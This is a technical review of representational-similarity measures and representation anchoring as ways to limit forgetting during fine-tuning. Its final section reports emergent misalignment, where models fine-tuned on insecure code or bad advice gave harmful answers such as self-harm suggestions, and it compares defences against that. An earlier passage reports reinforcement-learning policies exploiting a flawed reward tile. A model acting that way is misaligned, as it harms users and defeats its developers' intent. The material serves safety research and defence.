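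This function-matching loss has its minimum, zero, at $\theta_0$, so its gradient there is also zero. For a small change $\delta$ in the weights, the loss is approximately $\tfrac12\delta^\top\mathcal H\delta$, where the Hessian $\mathcal H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Each eigenvector of $\mathcal H$ is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss in that direction. A step along a sharp direction, one with a large eigenvalue, changes the outputs quickly, while a step along a flat direction, one with an eigenvalue near zero, barely changes them. Most directions are flat. In a small network with 4,611 weights, about 96% of the directions had less than a thousandth of the largest curvature.

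The search repeats three steps:

1. Move the weights a short distance along flat directions.
2. Take a few gradient steps on the function-matching loss to correct any drift in the outputs.
3. Accept the move if the remaining error is below a set limit. Otherwise undo it and halve the step size.

The curvature changes as the weights move, so the program has to keep recomputing the flat directions.

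To steer the search toward a goal $\varphi$, such as a lower CKA with the original network, Huang and colleagues filter the gradient of $\varphi$:

$$d=(I+\mathcal H/\mu)^{-1}\nabla\varphi$$

This multiplies the gradient's component along each eigenvector by $1/(1+h_i/\mu)$, where $h_i$ is the eigenvalue. A direction with $h_i=\mu$ keeps half its component, and one with $h_i=100\mu$ keeps about 1%. For a vision transformer with 22 million weights, $\mu$ was one ten-millionth of the largest eigenvalue. Storing that network's Hessian would take about two petabytes, so the program computes only Hessian-vector products, each of which takes about as long as computing one gradient.

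### A memory task and an image classifier

The small network has 64 recurrent neurons and three input channels, and must store whether the last signal on each channel was +1 or −1. After ordinary training, it holds each of the eight possible memories as a fixed point, a pattern of activity that stays constant when the input stops. These points form the corners of a cube.

When Huang and colleagues moved the weights in a random flat direction, the fixed points disappeared. Each memory became a region in which the activity keeps drifting, mostly in directions that do not affect the output. Steering the search to reduce CKA similarity changed the geometry much more than retraining from a new random start. All of these networks still solved the task with over 99.9% accuracy. The researchers then resumed ordinary training from the steered networks for 8,000 steps, and the new geometries persisted.

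The vision transformer, which classifies ImageNet photographs, could also change its geometry with little change in behaviour. The researchers held its outputs fixed on 512 photographs of places and searched for weights that lowered the highest CKA between any of its layers and any layer of the original. The weights changed by only 1.3%, yet the new network was less similar to the original than seven other trained models and an untrained one were. Its accuracy on ImageNet, which the search never used, fell by less than 1%. Random noise in the weights that reduced accuracy by the same amount left CKA above 0.98, so damage to the network does not explain the change.

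An alignment penalty usually pulls the student toward a different model, so another of their experiments is more relevant. They steered the same small transformer toward a larger frozen one, comparing the two at 13 depths on 256 images. Average CKA rose from 0.78 to 0.96, and the small model kept 96% of its original predictions on those images. On 5,000 ImageNet images not used in the search, it kept about 90% of its predictions and lost just over one percentage point of accuracy. The search optimised the match on the same images used to measure the 0.96, so the match may be weaker on others. The two models were also already fairly similar before steering.

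These results show that a network's geometry can change with little effect on task performance, but not that ordinary training finds such changes. On the memory task, the researchers compared their method with adding a similarity term to the task loss, in this case one that pushed the network away from its original geometry. The penalised network exceeded the limit on task loss within its first 20 of 600 steps, made nearly all of its change in geometry while the task loss was high, and only then recovered. At any given level of task loss, their method, which searches along flat directions, changed the geometry more. The gradient of a penalty that pulls toward a reference is not confined to flat directions either, so such a penalty may also hurt performance even when the geometry could change without doing so.

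### How much width is enough?

Theiss and colleagues prove an exact result for networks with one hidden layer. They group the neurons' contributions to the student's Gram matrix by feature, meaning a pattern of activity across the inputs:

$$K_S=\underbrace{\sum_\ell \gamma_\ell\, f_\ell f_\ell^\top}_{\text{essential}}+\underbrace{\sum_k \eta_k\, u_k u_k^\top}_{\text{auxiliary}}$$

The network needs the essential features to compute its function. The auxiliary features have no net effect on the output, either because their outgoing weights are zero or because their contributions cancel. In a ReLU network, rescaling can give $\gamma_\ell$ and $\eta_k$ any positive values without changing the function, so the auxiliary part can grow until it dominates the geometry.

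Theiss and colleagues measure similarity by the correlation between the off-diagonal entries of two Gram matrices. If the reference network has the same activation function and reads the same inputs, a wide enough student can bring this correlation as close to 1 as desired, even if the two networks compute entirely different functions. The student only needs copies of the reference's hidden neurons with outgoing weights of zero. Suppose the copies and the neurons that compute the student's output contribute equally large, uncorrelated parts to its Gram matrix, which gives a correlation of 0.71. Multiplying the copies' incoming weights by 10 multiplies their part by 100 and raises the correlation to 0.99995.

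The reference can also be an arbitrary table of similarities, such as one from brain recordings. In that case the theorem requires the $P$ inputs to be linearly independent after a constant 1 is appended to each. This is possible only if $P$ is at most one more than the number of values in an input. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, so the condition can hold for up to 3,073 images. A student can then get arbitrarily close to a correlation of 1 with any reference, or of −1, if its width is at least

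$$N^\star+\frac{P(P-1)}{2}-1$$

where $N^\star$ is the smallest width to which these symmetries can reduce the network. For 256 inputs this means 32,639 spare neurons, although fewer may be enough for a particular reference.

The construction also shows that a match achieved without changing behaviour can be useless. The student's alignment score is almost perfect, yet none of the copied features affects its output. They could help only if later training connected them to the output.

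Theiss and colleagues also remove most of this freedom by selecting, from the networks that compute a given function, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. This network has no auxiliary neurons, because they would add to the sum without contributing to the function. Under some further conditions, only one geometry remains, in which each feature counts according to its contribution to the function. Weight decay, a common addition to the training objective, penalises the same sum. A student that uses auxiliary neurons to match the reference therefore incurs a larger weight decay penalty, even if its task loss does not increase.

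### The case that hard tasks force agreement

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue for a closer tie between function and representation. They reason that a harder task has fewer solutions, so any two solutions are more likely to be alike. Yamins had earlier developed this idea informally with the philosopher Rosa Cao, and he and Nayebi now prove versions of it for networks that use ReLU or softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU.

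Their first theorem applies to two networks, A and B, whose values before the nonlinearity are related by an affine map (a linear map plus a shift) at two successive layers. Every neuron used for the task in A's earlier layer then corresponds to a single neuron in B, up to rescaling. A ReLU neuron counts as used if its input crosses zero somewhere in the data and its outgoing weights are not all zero. The proof relies on the kink in a ReLU's output at zero. An affine map can stretch or rotate the kinks but cannot remove them, so an affine map can relate the next layers only if the kinks line up.

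The measure of task difficulty is $m$, the smallest number of neurons that layer can use and still solve the task to a given accuracy. If the layer has $d$ neurons, at least a fraction $m/d$ of them must match. For example, if a task needs 600 neurons in a layer of 1,000, at least 60% must match.

The second theorem requires two networks to agree only at the final layer, up to an affine map. If they do, and each layer is minimal, meaning roughly that no neuron duplicates what others compute, then their neurons match at every layer. Networks with identical outputs automatically meet the final-layer condition. The theorem allows exceptions, but randomly chosen weights would have zero probability of being among them.

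Real networks agree only approximately, so Yamins and Nayebi also bound the share of neurons in layer $r$ that match with accuracy $\theta$ or better:

$$1-\frac{e^2\prod_\ell L_\ell^2}{(1-\theta)^2\,d_r}$$

Here $e$ is the mismatch at the final layer, $d_r$ is the number of neurons in layer $r$, and $L_\ell$ limits how much an error can grow when traced back through layer $\ell$. These factors multiply, so if each $L_\ell$ is 2, tracing back through five layers can multiply the squared error by up to 1,024. Yamins and Nayebi leave calculating these constants to future work, so it is unclear whether the bound guarantees anything for a network of realistic depth. They also leave open their assumptions that real networks and brains are close to minimal and that training does not favour the exceptional weights.

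### Do the two positions conflict?

They conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of similarity. An affine map can undo a stretch like student B's, but the stretch changes the Gram matrix. So even two minimal networks whose neurons correspond perfectly can have different geometries.

Yamins and Nayebi split the Gram matrix into a core that the task determines and a remainder that comes from symmetries such as duplication, and they acknowledge that the remainder can dominate a raw comparison. A student with spare neurons therefore has a lot of room to satisfy a penalty on Gram matrices without changing its function. A penalty with a linear projector, however, would have little to correct between two minimal networks that solve the same task, because a linear map already relates them. The theorems do not cover a reference model that solves a different task.

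The dispute is about how close trained networks are to minimal. Theiss and colleagues point out that models usually grow along with their tasks, so harder tasks don't necessarily leave less freedom. Yamins and Nayebi reply that larger models keep improving, which suggests that the extra neurons are useful. They propose measuring this by pruning networks or narrowing their layers.

Huang and colleagues steered the memory network toward removable neurons and cut it from 64 neurons to 11 with no loss of accuracy, so the original network was far from minimal. But remembering three bits is an easy task. They also trained small image classifiers of different widths on 7 to 100 categories. The share of flat directions grew with width and shrank as they added categories, and the directions that the search followed became more sensitive. Contravariance predicts this trend, yet even the narrowest network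 on the hardest task kept a large share of flat directions.

An affine map might still relate the old and new representations in their vision transformer, so the large drop in CKA does not refute contravariance. Their experiment with Brain-Score tests contravariance more directly. Brain-Score fits a linear map from a network's activations to recordings from monkey visual cortex and measures how well the map predicts new responses. While holding a transformer's outputs nearly fixed, they moved its score between 0.618 and 0.719, a range of 0.101, compared with 0.074 across seven different architectures. The range shrank to 0.039 on images and recording sites that the search had not used. The linear map has only 25 components, so rescaling the activations could account for some of the change.

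Contravariance also assumes that the two networks have learned nearly the same function, which noisy data can prevent. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained pairs of networks on separate noisy samples of the same task. For two-layer linear networks with more training examples than input dimensions, they derive the correlation between the learned representations:

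$$\rho=\frac{\mathrm{SNR}}{\mathrm{SNR}+\frac{1}{\alpha-1}}$$

SNR is the ratio of signal variance to noise variance, and $\alpha$ is the number of examples per input dimension. With an SNR of 5, the correlation is 0.83 at $\alpha=2$ but only 0.33 at $\alpha=1.1$, where the networks have barely enough data to average out the noise. Alignment was also lowest near this kind of threshold in nonlinear networks and on real data. More closely aligned networks did not always generalise better, so alignment between two networks does not by itself show that either generalises well.

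### Matched performance, different robustness

"The same behaviour" can have several meanings, and a task loss enforces only a weak one. Huang and colleagues compared three constraints on 512 ImageNet photographs while moving the vision transformer away from its original geometry. The table shows how many of its predictions on those photographs stayed the same once CKA had fallen by 0.4.

| What the search held fixed | Numbers held fixed | Predictions unchanged |
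|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 outputs for each image | 512,000 | 99.4% |
| The loss on each image | 512 | 89.4% |
| The average loss | 1 | 81.1% |

Fine-tuning normally minimises a loss averaged over examples, so an alignment penalty could change which examples the student gets right without changing the task loss.

Even networks that agree closely on familiar inputs can behave differently in other conditions. The memory network that Huang and colleagues steered against CKA recovered less well than the original when they disturbed its activity. Another, steered to change its dynamics, lost its memories during long gaps without input. The vision transformer, however, still succeeded and failed on largely the same images as the original when tested on three unusual versions of ImageNet, including sketches. It agreed with the original about as much as, and generally more than, networks produced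 by repeating the last stage of training with a different random seed did.

A change in representation can also improve robustness. In a test on a simulated fly that follows an odour to its source, the search preserved an estimate of the fly's reward instead of its actions. The new policy kept closer to the edge of the odour plume and earned a comparable reward. When the wind changed direction midway, it found the source more than twice as often as the original. In a simulated boat race, preserving reward instead of actions was harmful. Ten policies had learned to circle the track properly, but the search preserved a flawed reward for entering certain tiles. The three policies that changed most ended up moving on and off one tile to collect the reward without making progress.

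### High similarity without the same information

A student can also score highly on similarity and still lack information that the reference contains. Cloos, Li and colleagues showed this in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) without training a network. They started with random numbers and adjusted them by gradient descent until the numbers scored close to the maximum for similarity to recordings from monkey brains. During this process, they tested whether a simple classifier could read the experimental variables, such as the direction of a reach, from the adjusted numbers.

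In one of five datasets, CKA came close to 1 while the classifier still did worse than on the real recordings. An angular version of Procrustes similarity had no single threshold for a good score. It had to exceed about 0.5 in one dataset and 0.8 in another before the classifier could recover most of the information.

Cloos and colleagues trace the problem to the order in which the optimisation captures the reference's principal components, the directions in which its activity varies most. In a test with two components, optimising either score made the data capture the larger one early. The smaller one followed soon after under Procrustes, but under CKA it appeared only when the score was already very high. This delay occurs because CKA emphasises high-variance directions. If the first component has ten times the variance of the second, a student that reproduces the first perfectly but lacks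 the second entirely has a CKA of $10/\sqrt{101}\approx0.995$. Its angular Procrustes score is about 0.8. Converting CKA to an angle in the same way gives 0.94, so the choice of scale explains only part of the difference.

The missing component adds only 0.005 to a penalty of $1-\mathrm{CKA}$, so the penalty does little to make the network learn it. During fine-tuning, the task loss would push the network to learn the component if the task needed it. The risk is greater for abilities that the penalty is meant to preserve but the task does not use. Procrustes distance is safer in this respect. When Cloos and colleagues optimised both scores together on one dataset, a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but the converse did not hold.

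Procrustes distance and CKA both ignore rotations, so neither depends on how a representation is divided among individual neurons. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and added a loss that pushed each neuron to specialise in one digit. Accuracy stayed near 98.5%. The table compares 20 networks trained with the extra loss and 20 without it, using the ordinary networks as the reference. RSA, or representational similarity analysis, correlates two tables of similarities between inputs. The last similarity score applies the Gromov-Wasserstein distance to neurons instead of inputs, so it measures whether the neurons form the same kinds of groups.

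| Measure | Ordinary networks | Specialised neurons |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes fit | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity of neuron organisation | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

The first three differences were not statistically significant, but the last two were. The drop in accuracy on blurred digits is modest, but it means that the reorganisation somewhat affected behaviour outside the training data. A CKA or Procrustes penalty tied to the ordinary networks would have done little to prevent the reorganisation, because both scores were already as high as those between two ordinary networks.

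## Does anchoring a model to its own earlier representations prevent forgetting?

Fine-tuning can erase abilities because the same weights serve many tasks, while the loss measures performance on only one. Mixing in the original training data would help, but those data are often private or too large to reuse. Anchoring needs only the fine-tuning data, which it runs through both the model being trained and a frozen copy of the starting model, penalising differences between their activations.

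It is not obvious that this should work, because the penalty depends only on the fine-tuning inputs, while the abilities at risk involve other inputs. A single linear layer shows why it might. If the layer starts with weights $W_0$ and now has weights $W$, the average penalty over inputs $x$ is

$$\mathbb E\lVert (W-W_0)x\rVert^2=\mathrm{tr}\big[(W-W_0)\,\Sigma\,(W-W_0)^\top\big],\qquad \Sigma=\mathbb E[xx^\top]$$

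Anchoring a linear layer's outputs to their original values penalises changes to its weights $W$, weighting each input direction by how strongly it is present in the fine-tuning data. L2-SP, the plain weight penalty, weights all directions equally. Gradient descent on the task loss changes $W$ only along directions present in the fine-tuning inputs, so the anchor penalises the changes that can cause forgetting. It protects least in directions that are only slightly present in the new data but matter heavily for other tasks. In a deep network the earlier layers also change, so only experiments can show how far the protection extends.

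### LDIFS

Mukhoti and colleagues ran such experiments on CLIP, the image-caption model, in 2023. Their penalty, LDIFS (for "$\ell_2$ distance in feature space"), joins the activations from several depths of the image encoder into one vector and measures its squared distance from the original encoder's vector, averaged over the training images.

To measure forgetting, the researchers froze the fine-tuned encoder, trained a linear classifier on its features for a different dataset, and subtracted the original encoder's accuracy on the same test from the result. They avoided CLIP's usual method of classifying an image by comparing it with written class names, because fine-tuning the image encoder alone can break its match with the text encoder even when the features still separate the classes.

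They fine-tuned on ten datasets in turn. The table shows five of them. Each cell gives accuracy on the fine-tuning task, followed by the average change on the other datasets in percentage points.

| Fine-tuned on | No penalty | L2-SP | LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 97.5 / −8.7 | 96.5 / −2.1 | 97.0 / −0.3 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.7 / −6.0 | 99.2 / +1.5 | 99.5 / +2.6 |
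| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 98.9 / −3.8 | 98.2 / −0.9 | 98.2 / +1.3 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 98.5 / −0.9 | 95.0 / +1.2 | 97.8 / +1.3 |
| ImageNet | 82.1 / −0.9 | 80.8 / −0.1 | 82.2 / +0.4 |

LDIFS preserved the other datasets best in eight of the ten cases. In eight cases the average change was positive, so the features became slightly more useful for tasks outside the fine-tuning data. Compared with no penalty, LDIFS lowered accuracy on the fine-tuning task for six datasets, by at most 0.7 points, and raised it for the other four. The averages hide some asymmetry between datasets. Fine-tuning on satellite images improved the features for house numbers by 3.0 points, while fine-tuning on house numbers made them 0.8 points worse for satellite images.

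The benefit persisted when the researchers trained on several tasks in a row. After training on house numbers, then CIFAR-10, then aerial scenes, the model lost 6.5 points on house numbers without a penalty, 0.4 with LDIFS, and 3.8 with Learning without Forgetting, an older method that preserves the model's outputs.

Mukhoti and colleagues tested LDIFS only on image encoders and classification. They also warn that anchoring preserves the original model's biases as well as its knowledge. Kaczér and colleagues later tried LDIFS on language models as a defence against emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning leads to broadly harmful behaviour.

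### A robot policy anchored at every layer

Robot control is a harder test because the model has to learn a new kind of output. Dalal and colleagues, whose ordinary fine-tuning left a robot reaching for the green mug when told to take the pink one, call their remedy Anchor-Align. It adds two losses to the usual one, which trains the model to copy demonstrated movements. The first is the anchor:

$$\frac{1}{24\,N\,d}\;\sum_{\ell=1}^{24}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\lVert s_{\ell,i}-r_{\ell,i}\rVert^2$$

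Here $s_{\ell,i}$ and $r_{\ell,i}$ are the activations of the student and the frozen copy for token $i$ at layer $\ell$, and $d$ is the number of activations per token. The sum covers all 24 layers of the language model. The $N$ tokens are those of the camera images and the instruction. The penalty excludes the extra tokens that collect information for the movement, so their activations can change freely.

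The second loss links language to movement. A program labels each demonstrated movement with one of six words for its main direction, such as "left" or "up". The model has to predict this word from its activations on the same camera images and instruction. This loss has a weight of 0.02, and the anchor has a weight of 0.05.

The researchers tested the policies in simulation on two benchmarks that change the scene after training. LIBERO-PRO rewords the instruction, replaces objects with unfamiliar versions or swaps their positions. LIBERO-Plus changes conditions such as lighting, camera angle and the arm's starting pose. The base method, VLA-Adapter, trains the same model without the two extra losses. The table gives success rates in percent.

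| Test | Frozen language model | Base method | Anchor-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-PRO, average | 43.1 | 61.0 | 71.9 |
| Reworded instructions | 56.0 | 91.1 | 97.0 |
| Unfamiliar objects | 73.4 | 89.6 | 96.2 |
| Exchanged positions | 0.0 | 2.3 | 22.6 |
| LIBERO-Plus, average | 59.9 | 85.1 | 90.3 |

The frozen model forgets nothing but performs worst, so the language model has to change for the robot to act well. Anchoring allows some change while limiting forgetting. On the four standard LIBERO test suites, which use familiar scenes, Anchor-Align matched the base method on one and beat it by 1.2 to 2.4 points on the others. Its largest gain came in tests that exchanged positions, where the base policy usually repeats the movement it memorised, but Anchor-Align still failed in more than three quarters of those trials.

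In the mug test on a real robot, Anchor-Align picked up the pink mug in all 20 trials and placed it on the plate in 8. The full method made each training step 28% slower, mostly because the frozen copy also has to process every batch.

### What the anchor contributes

The results so far come from training with both losses together. Dalal and colleagues also trained with each loss alone, and compared the anchor with other ways of limiting change. Several of these involve LoRA adapters, small trainable matrices whose product is added to each original weight matrix.

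| Training | LIBERO-PRO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Base method | 61.0 | 85.1 |
| Direction words only | 65.9 | 88.6 |
| Anchor only | 68.1 | 87.3 |
| Anchor and direction words | 71.9 | 90.3 |
| Anchor and permuted direction words | 61.4 | 84.9 |
| Anchor and unrelated words | 63.3 | 85.7 |
| Penalty on weight changes, set by module (MAPS) | 64.9 | 86.3 |
| Weight decay on the adapters | 62.4 | 85.6 |
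| Adapter changes scaled to 90% after training | 61.8 | 85.0 |
| Adapters of half the rank | 60.0 | 80.4 |
| One tenth of the learning rate | 55.8 | 71.3 |

On LIBERO-PRO, which changes the objects or instructions, the anchor alone added 7.1 points and the direction words alone added 4.9. On LIBERO-Plus, which mixes visual and physical changes, the anchor alone added 2.2 points and the direction words alone added 3.5. Together they added 10.9 points on LIBERO-PRO and 5.2 on LIBERO-Plus, slightly less than the sum of their separate effects.

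The anchor was still active in the two rows with wrong words. With permuted words (for example, "right" as the label for a forward movement), LIBERO-PRO success fell to 61.4%, almost the base method's level. So a misleading second loss can cancel nearly all of the anchor's benefit, even when the anchor's weight is unchanged.

The anchor also beat every other way of limiting change, including weight decay, which shrinks the adapters' changes toward zero much as L2-SP does. It beat the strongest alternative, MAPS, by 3.2 and 1.0 points. MAPS restricts the vision layers more tightly than the layers closer to the action output. Training more slowly or with fewer adjustable weights was worse than the base method, so less change is not always better. The researchers report repeated runs only for the full and base methods, with standard deviations of at most 0.7 points across five seeds. If the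 other methods' scores vary as little, the 3.2-point lead is probably real, but the 1.0-point lead is less certain.

The anchor reduces drift inside the model. After ordinary fine-tuning, CKA between the text tokens of the new and original models fell to 0.34 at the last layer. With the anchor alone, it averaged 0.95 across layers, and the researchers report 0.91 for the full method. High scores are expected because the anchor penalises drift directly, so accuracy on questions about images is a better test of forgetting. The full method kept about 65% of the original accuracy despite its CKA of 0.91, compared with about 6% for ordinary fine-tuning. Part of the remaining loss may come from changes in the image tokens, which this CKA score leaves out, or in low-variance directions, to which CKA is insensitive.

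The anchor also makes the model learn less about its training scenes. Linear classifiers trained to read the direction of movement from the last layer were 86.0% accurate in familiar scenes for the base method and 70.7% for the anchor alone. On an unfamiliar set of tasks, the anchor alone did better, at 28.5% against 21.4%. This suggests that the anchor holds back features that work only in the training scenes. Adding the direction words raised accuracy to 94.4% in familiar scenes and 30.3% on the unfamiliar tasks, so the anchored model could represent the missing information but needed a loss that trained it to do so.

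### Preserving similarities instead of activations

Pointwise anchors such as LDIFS and Anchor-Align penalise any movement of an activation vector, including a rotation of all the vectors together. *DINOv3* introduced Gram anchoring, which preserves only the similarities among the patches of an image.

The problem arose when the 6.7-billion-parameter model was trained for a very long time without labels. It kept getting better at classifying whole images, but its ability to mark out the objects within an image peaked at around 200,000 iterations and then declined. Early in training, a patch's features resembled those of related patches nearby, but later they also resembled those of many irrelevant patches. To counter this, the researchers penalised the squared Gram distance between the student's patch vectors and an earlier checkpoint's, with every vector scaled to length 1. They introduced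 the penalty only after a million iterations, yet segmentation (labelling every part of an image) improved within the next 10,000. The score on ADE20k, a standard segmentation test, rose from 50.3 to 53.6. It reached 55.7 when the reference processed the images at twice the resolution and its features were averaged down to the student's grid. Accuracy on ImageNet barely changed, from 88.2% to 88.0%.

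The anchor thus repaired damage that had already happened, but such repair depends on a good reference. Checkpoints from 100,000 and 200,000 iterations worked equally well, but one from a million iterations was worse because its patch features had degraded. *HERO*, the model for microscope images, also uses a reference from before the decline.

According to *GramLoop* (2026), "individual features may change, provided that their relational structure remains consistent". Because the penalty compares patches only within one image, the patch features could even rotate differently in each image without increasing the penalty.

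*LACE* (Jang, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2026) used this freedom to make a small DINOv3 model represent human and robot hands similarly, so that a robot could learn from human demonstrations. Its main loss trains the patch showing, for example, a robot's thumb to have the same similarities to all the patches in a human image as the human thumb has. This requires the robot thumb's vector to move, which a pointwise anchor to the original model would resist. A Gram loss allows the movement more easily because the two hands usually appear in different images, but it still resists changes in how similar a hand's patches are to its background.

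The researchers varied the weight of the Gram loss. The last column gives the average distance in pixels between the correct point on a hand and the point the features matched to it.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20k segmentation | Human–robot matching error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.7 | 42.1 | 87.0 |
| Fine-tuned, weight 0 | 73.1 | 38.5 | 19.2 |
| Fine-tuned, weight 1 | 74.9 | 40.4 | 19.6 |
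| Fine-tuned, weight 10 | 75.1 | 40.5 | 20.2 |
| Fine-tuned, weight 100 | 75.1 | 40.8 | 24.3 |

With a weight of 1, the Gram loss reduced forgetting, roughly halving the decline on both general tests, and hardly affected the matching. Raising the weight to 100 preserved little more of the general performance and made the matching worse.

One likely reason is that the reference moves. Jang and colleagues compare the student with a running average of its own weights, which keeps 99.9% of its value at each step and takes the rest from the student. After 10,000 steps, the original weights make up less than 0.01% of the average. This slows drift but cannot pull the student back to where it started. Jang and colleagues chose a moving reference so that the hands' features could change gradually. DINOv3's reference also moves, since a recent copy replaces it every 10,000 iterations. In addition,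 the ImageNet test uses a separate summary vector for the whole image, which the Gram loss on patches does not directly constrain.

The freedom to rotate is a drawback when other systems depend on the features. As Jang and colleagues point out, a robot or language model built on the original features would need expensive retraining if the whole feature space rotated, even if every similarity stayed the same. In their visualisations, training with the Gram loss moved the features of the hands but kept those of other objects close to the original, whereas training without it moved all of them. This is encouraging, but the loss does not guarantee it, because it does not penalise a rotation shared by all the patches. They did not test a pointwise penalty, so it is unclear how much the extra freedom helped.

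### Penalising similarity during recovery

If similarity to the earlier model helps a network keep its abilities, preventing that similarity should weaken those abilities. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs*, tested this on language models that had lost accuracy through fine-tuning on another task, quantisation (storing the weights in 4 bits) or pruning (removing 40% or 50% of the weights). To repair a model, they had it generate answers and trained its output probabilities to match those of the undamaged version.

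For forgetting and quantisation, the paper also repeats the repair with an added term $+\lambda\,\mathrm{CKA}$, which penalises similarity to the undamaged model at the last hidden layer. The table gives accuracy on science questions for Qwen3.5-9B, averaged over three seeds. The averages come from the individual runs because the paper's summary tables do not always match them.

| Stage | Forgetting: accuracy | Forgetting: CKA | Quantisation: accuracy | Quantisation: CKA |
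|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 56.0 | 0.984 | 54.0 | 0.987 |
| Repaired, λ = 0 | 62.5 | 0.989 | 62.9 | 0.988 |
| Repaired, λ = 0.1 | 61.7 | 0.185 | 60.9 | 0.372 |
| Repaired, λ = 0.3 | 58.9 | 0.143 | 60.2 | 0.334 |

At λ = 0.3, accuracy was 2.2 to 3.7 points lower than without the penalty in all six runs. At λ = 0.1, the results were mixed, with one run improving and another unchanged. In a single run on a quantised Gemma-4-12B, the gain on science questions shrank from 8.1 points to 2.2 at λ = 0.3. The results show the effect for forgetting as well as quantisation, although some passages of the paper limit it to quantisation.

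For pruning, Liu and colleagues only measured CKA before and after repair, and did not run this test. They concluded that pruned models recover without becoming more similar to the original. In their largest counterexample, tool-use questions after 50% pruning, accuracy rose by 9.3 points while CKA fell from 0.666 to 0.541. This is weak evidence because pruning had not lowered accuracy on these questions, so the gain was new learning and not recovery. On science questions, accuracy did recover by 6.3 points and CKA rose by 0.007. They count this as evidence against a link between recovery and similarity, yet count a rise of 0.009 on the same questions after quantisation as evidence for one.

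The penalty experiments are more informative, but they test a much larger change than the one that normally occurs. The model that had forgotten still had a CKA of 0.984, and ordinary repair raised it by only 0.005, whereas the penalty pushed it below 0.2. The lower accuracy could therefore come from this large change in the last layer rather than from blocking a return to the original geometry. Even so, at λ = 0.1 the models kept a surprising 88% of the usual recovery from forgetting, and their outputs stayed close to the reference's. A more direct test would hold CKA at 0.984 during repair, blocking only the small rise that normally accompanies recovery.

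## Does anchoring representations keep a language model safe during fine-tuning?

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests and give sound advice, but later fine-tuning can undo this training, just as it can erase other abilities. If the loss of safe behaviour is a form of forgetting, anchoring the model to its safe starting point should help prevent it. In this section, "misaligned" has its AI safety sense.

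### Emergent misalignment

A surprising failure of this kind is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 when they fine-tuned models to answer coding requests with code that had hidden security flaws. The models also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as suggesting self-harm in reply to an everyday lifestyle question.

Kaczér and colleagues review several explanations, two of which have different implications for anchoring. One is that the model forgets its safety training. Fine-tuning on harmless data also causes some misalignment, though much less, which supports this explanation. The other is that becoming harmful in general takes a smaller change to the weights than becoming harmful in only one area. If so, penalising the total change might do little to prevent the general shift. However, this finding concerns weights and may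 not apply to activations.

### Five defences

Kaczér and colleagues looked for a defence that a company could use when it lets customers fine-tune its models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on four datasets of subtly harmful answers: insecure code, and bad legal, medical and security advice. Each run made one pass through about 5,400 examples and trained only LoRA adapters. They compared five defences:

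- LDIFS, the feature penalty that Mukhoti and colleagues developed for CLIP, here applied to every fifth layer and all tokens.
- A KL penalty on the output probabilities for the same training examples.
- Preventive steering, which adds a direction associated with "evil" answers to the activations during training. The weights then don't need to move in that direction to fit the harmful data.
- Inoculation prompting, which has a similar aim and tells the model during training that it is a malicious assistant.
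- Interleaving, which mixes ordinary, safe examples into the training data.

The test for emergent misalignment consisted of 24 open-ended questions unrelated to each model's training data. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

They also measured harmful answers to new questions from the training domain. A high rate there is good for this purpose, because it means the defence did not stop the model from learning from the customer's data. Each cell gives the percentage of misaligned answers for the 7B model, first on the unrelated questions and then in the training domain. Before fine-tuning, the rate on the unrelated questions was 0.08%.

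| Training data | No defence | LDIFS | KL penalty | Steering | Selected safe data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.01 / 51.60 | 3.64 / 52.98 | 0.38 / 25.69 | 0.08 / 51.28 | 0.30 / 52.80 |
| Legal | 25.29 / 22.73 | 26.75 / 22.03 | 2.21 / 8.73 | 1.00 / 3.93 | 0.79 / 21.73 |
| Medical | 19.75 / 51.73 | 20.21 / 51.27 | 1.58 / 35.77 | 0.17 / 29.67 | 1.48 / 52.35 |
| Security | 26.25 / 16.83 | 24.42 / 17.70 | 2.04 / 6.57 | 1.75 / 6.17 | 1.26 / 18.23 |

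LDIFS had almost no effect on either measure. The KL penalty removed more than 90% of the emergent misalignment on every dataset, but it also reduced what the model learned in the training domain by 31% to 62%.

The method in the last column, a form of interleaving that adds only 5% more data, gave the best overall result. Kaczér and colleagues selected examples to which an aligned model assigns much higher probability than deliberately misaligned models do. They then removed refusals, which had made the fine-tuned model less coherent. This defence prevented most of the emergent misalignment without reducing what the model learned in the training domain.

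The 32B model was more vulnerable. Without a defence, it gave misaligned answers to 35–41% of the unrelated questions after training on any of the three advice datasets. The KL penalty lowered this rate to 2.5–5.8%, and 5% selected safe data lowered it to 4.0–7.9%. With 50% selected safe data, the rate was below 0.5%. Kaczér and colleagues give no LDIFS results for this size.

Every result comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. For example, the paper gives the KL penalty's result on legal advice as 2.21% in one table and 2.96% in another. The gap between the KL penalty and LDIFS is far too large to be explained by variation between runs.

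### The cost on harmless tasks

The KL penalty did the most damage on an artificial arithmetic task that Kaczér and colleagues created, in which the operators change meaning. In the simplest version, plus means times and times means plus. The model solved 30.0% of these problems after plain fine-tuning and 29.4% with LDIFS. With the KL penalty it solved none, the same as before training. The pattern was the same in two harder versions. The KL penalty probably blocked learning because the reference model gives every correct answer in this task a probability near zero, and the KL divergence becomes very large when the fine-tuned model gives such an answer a high probability.

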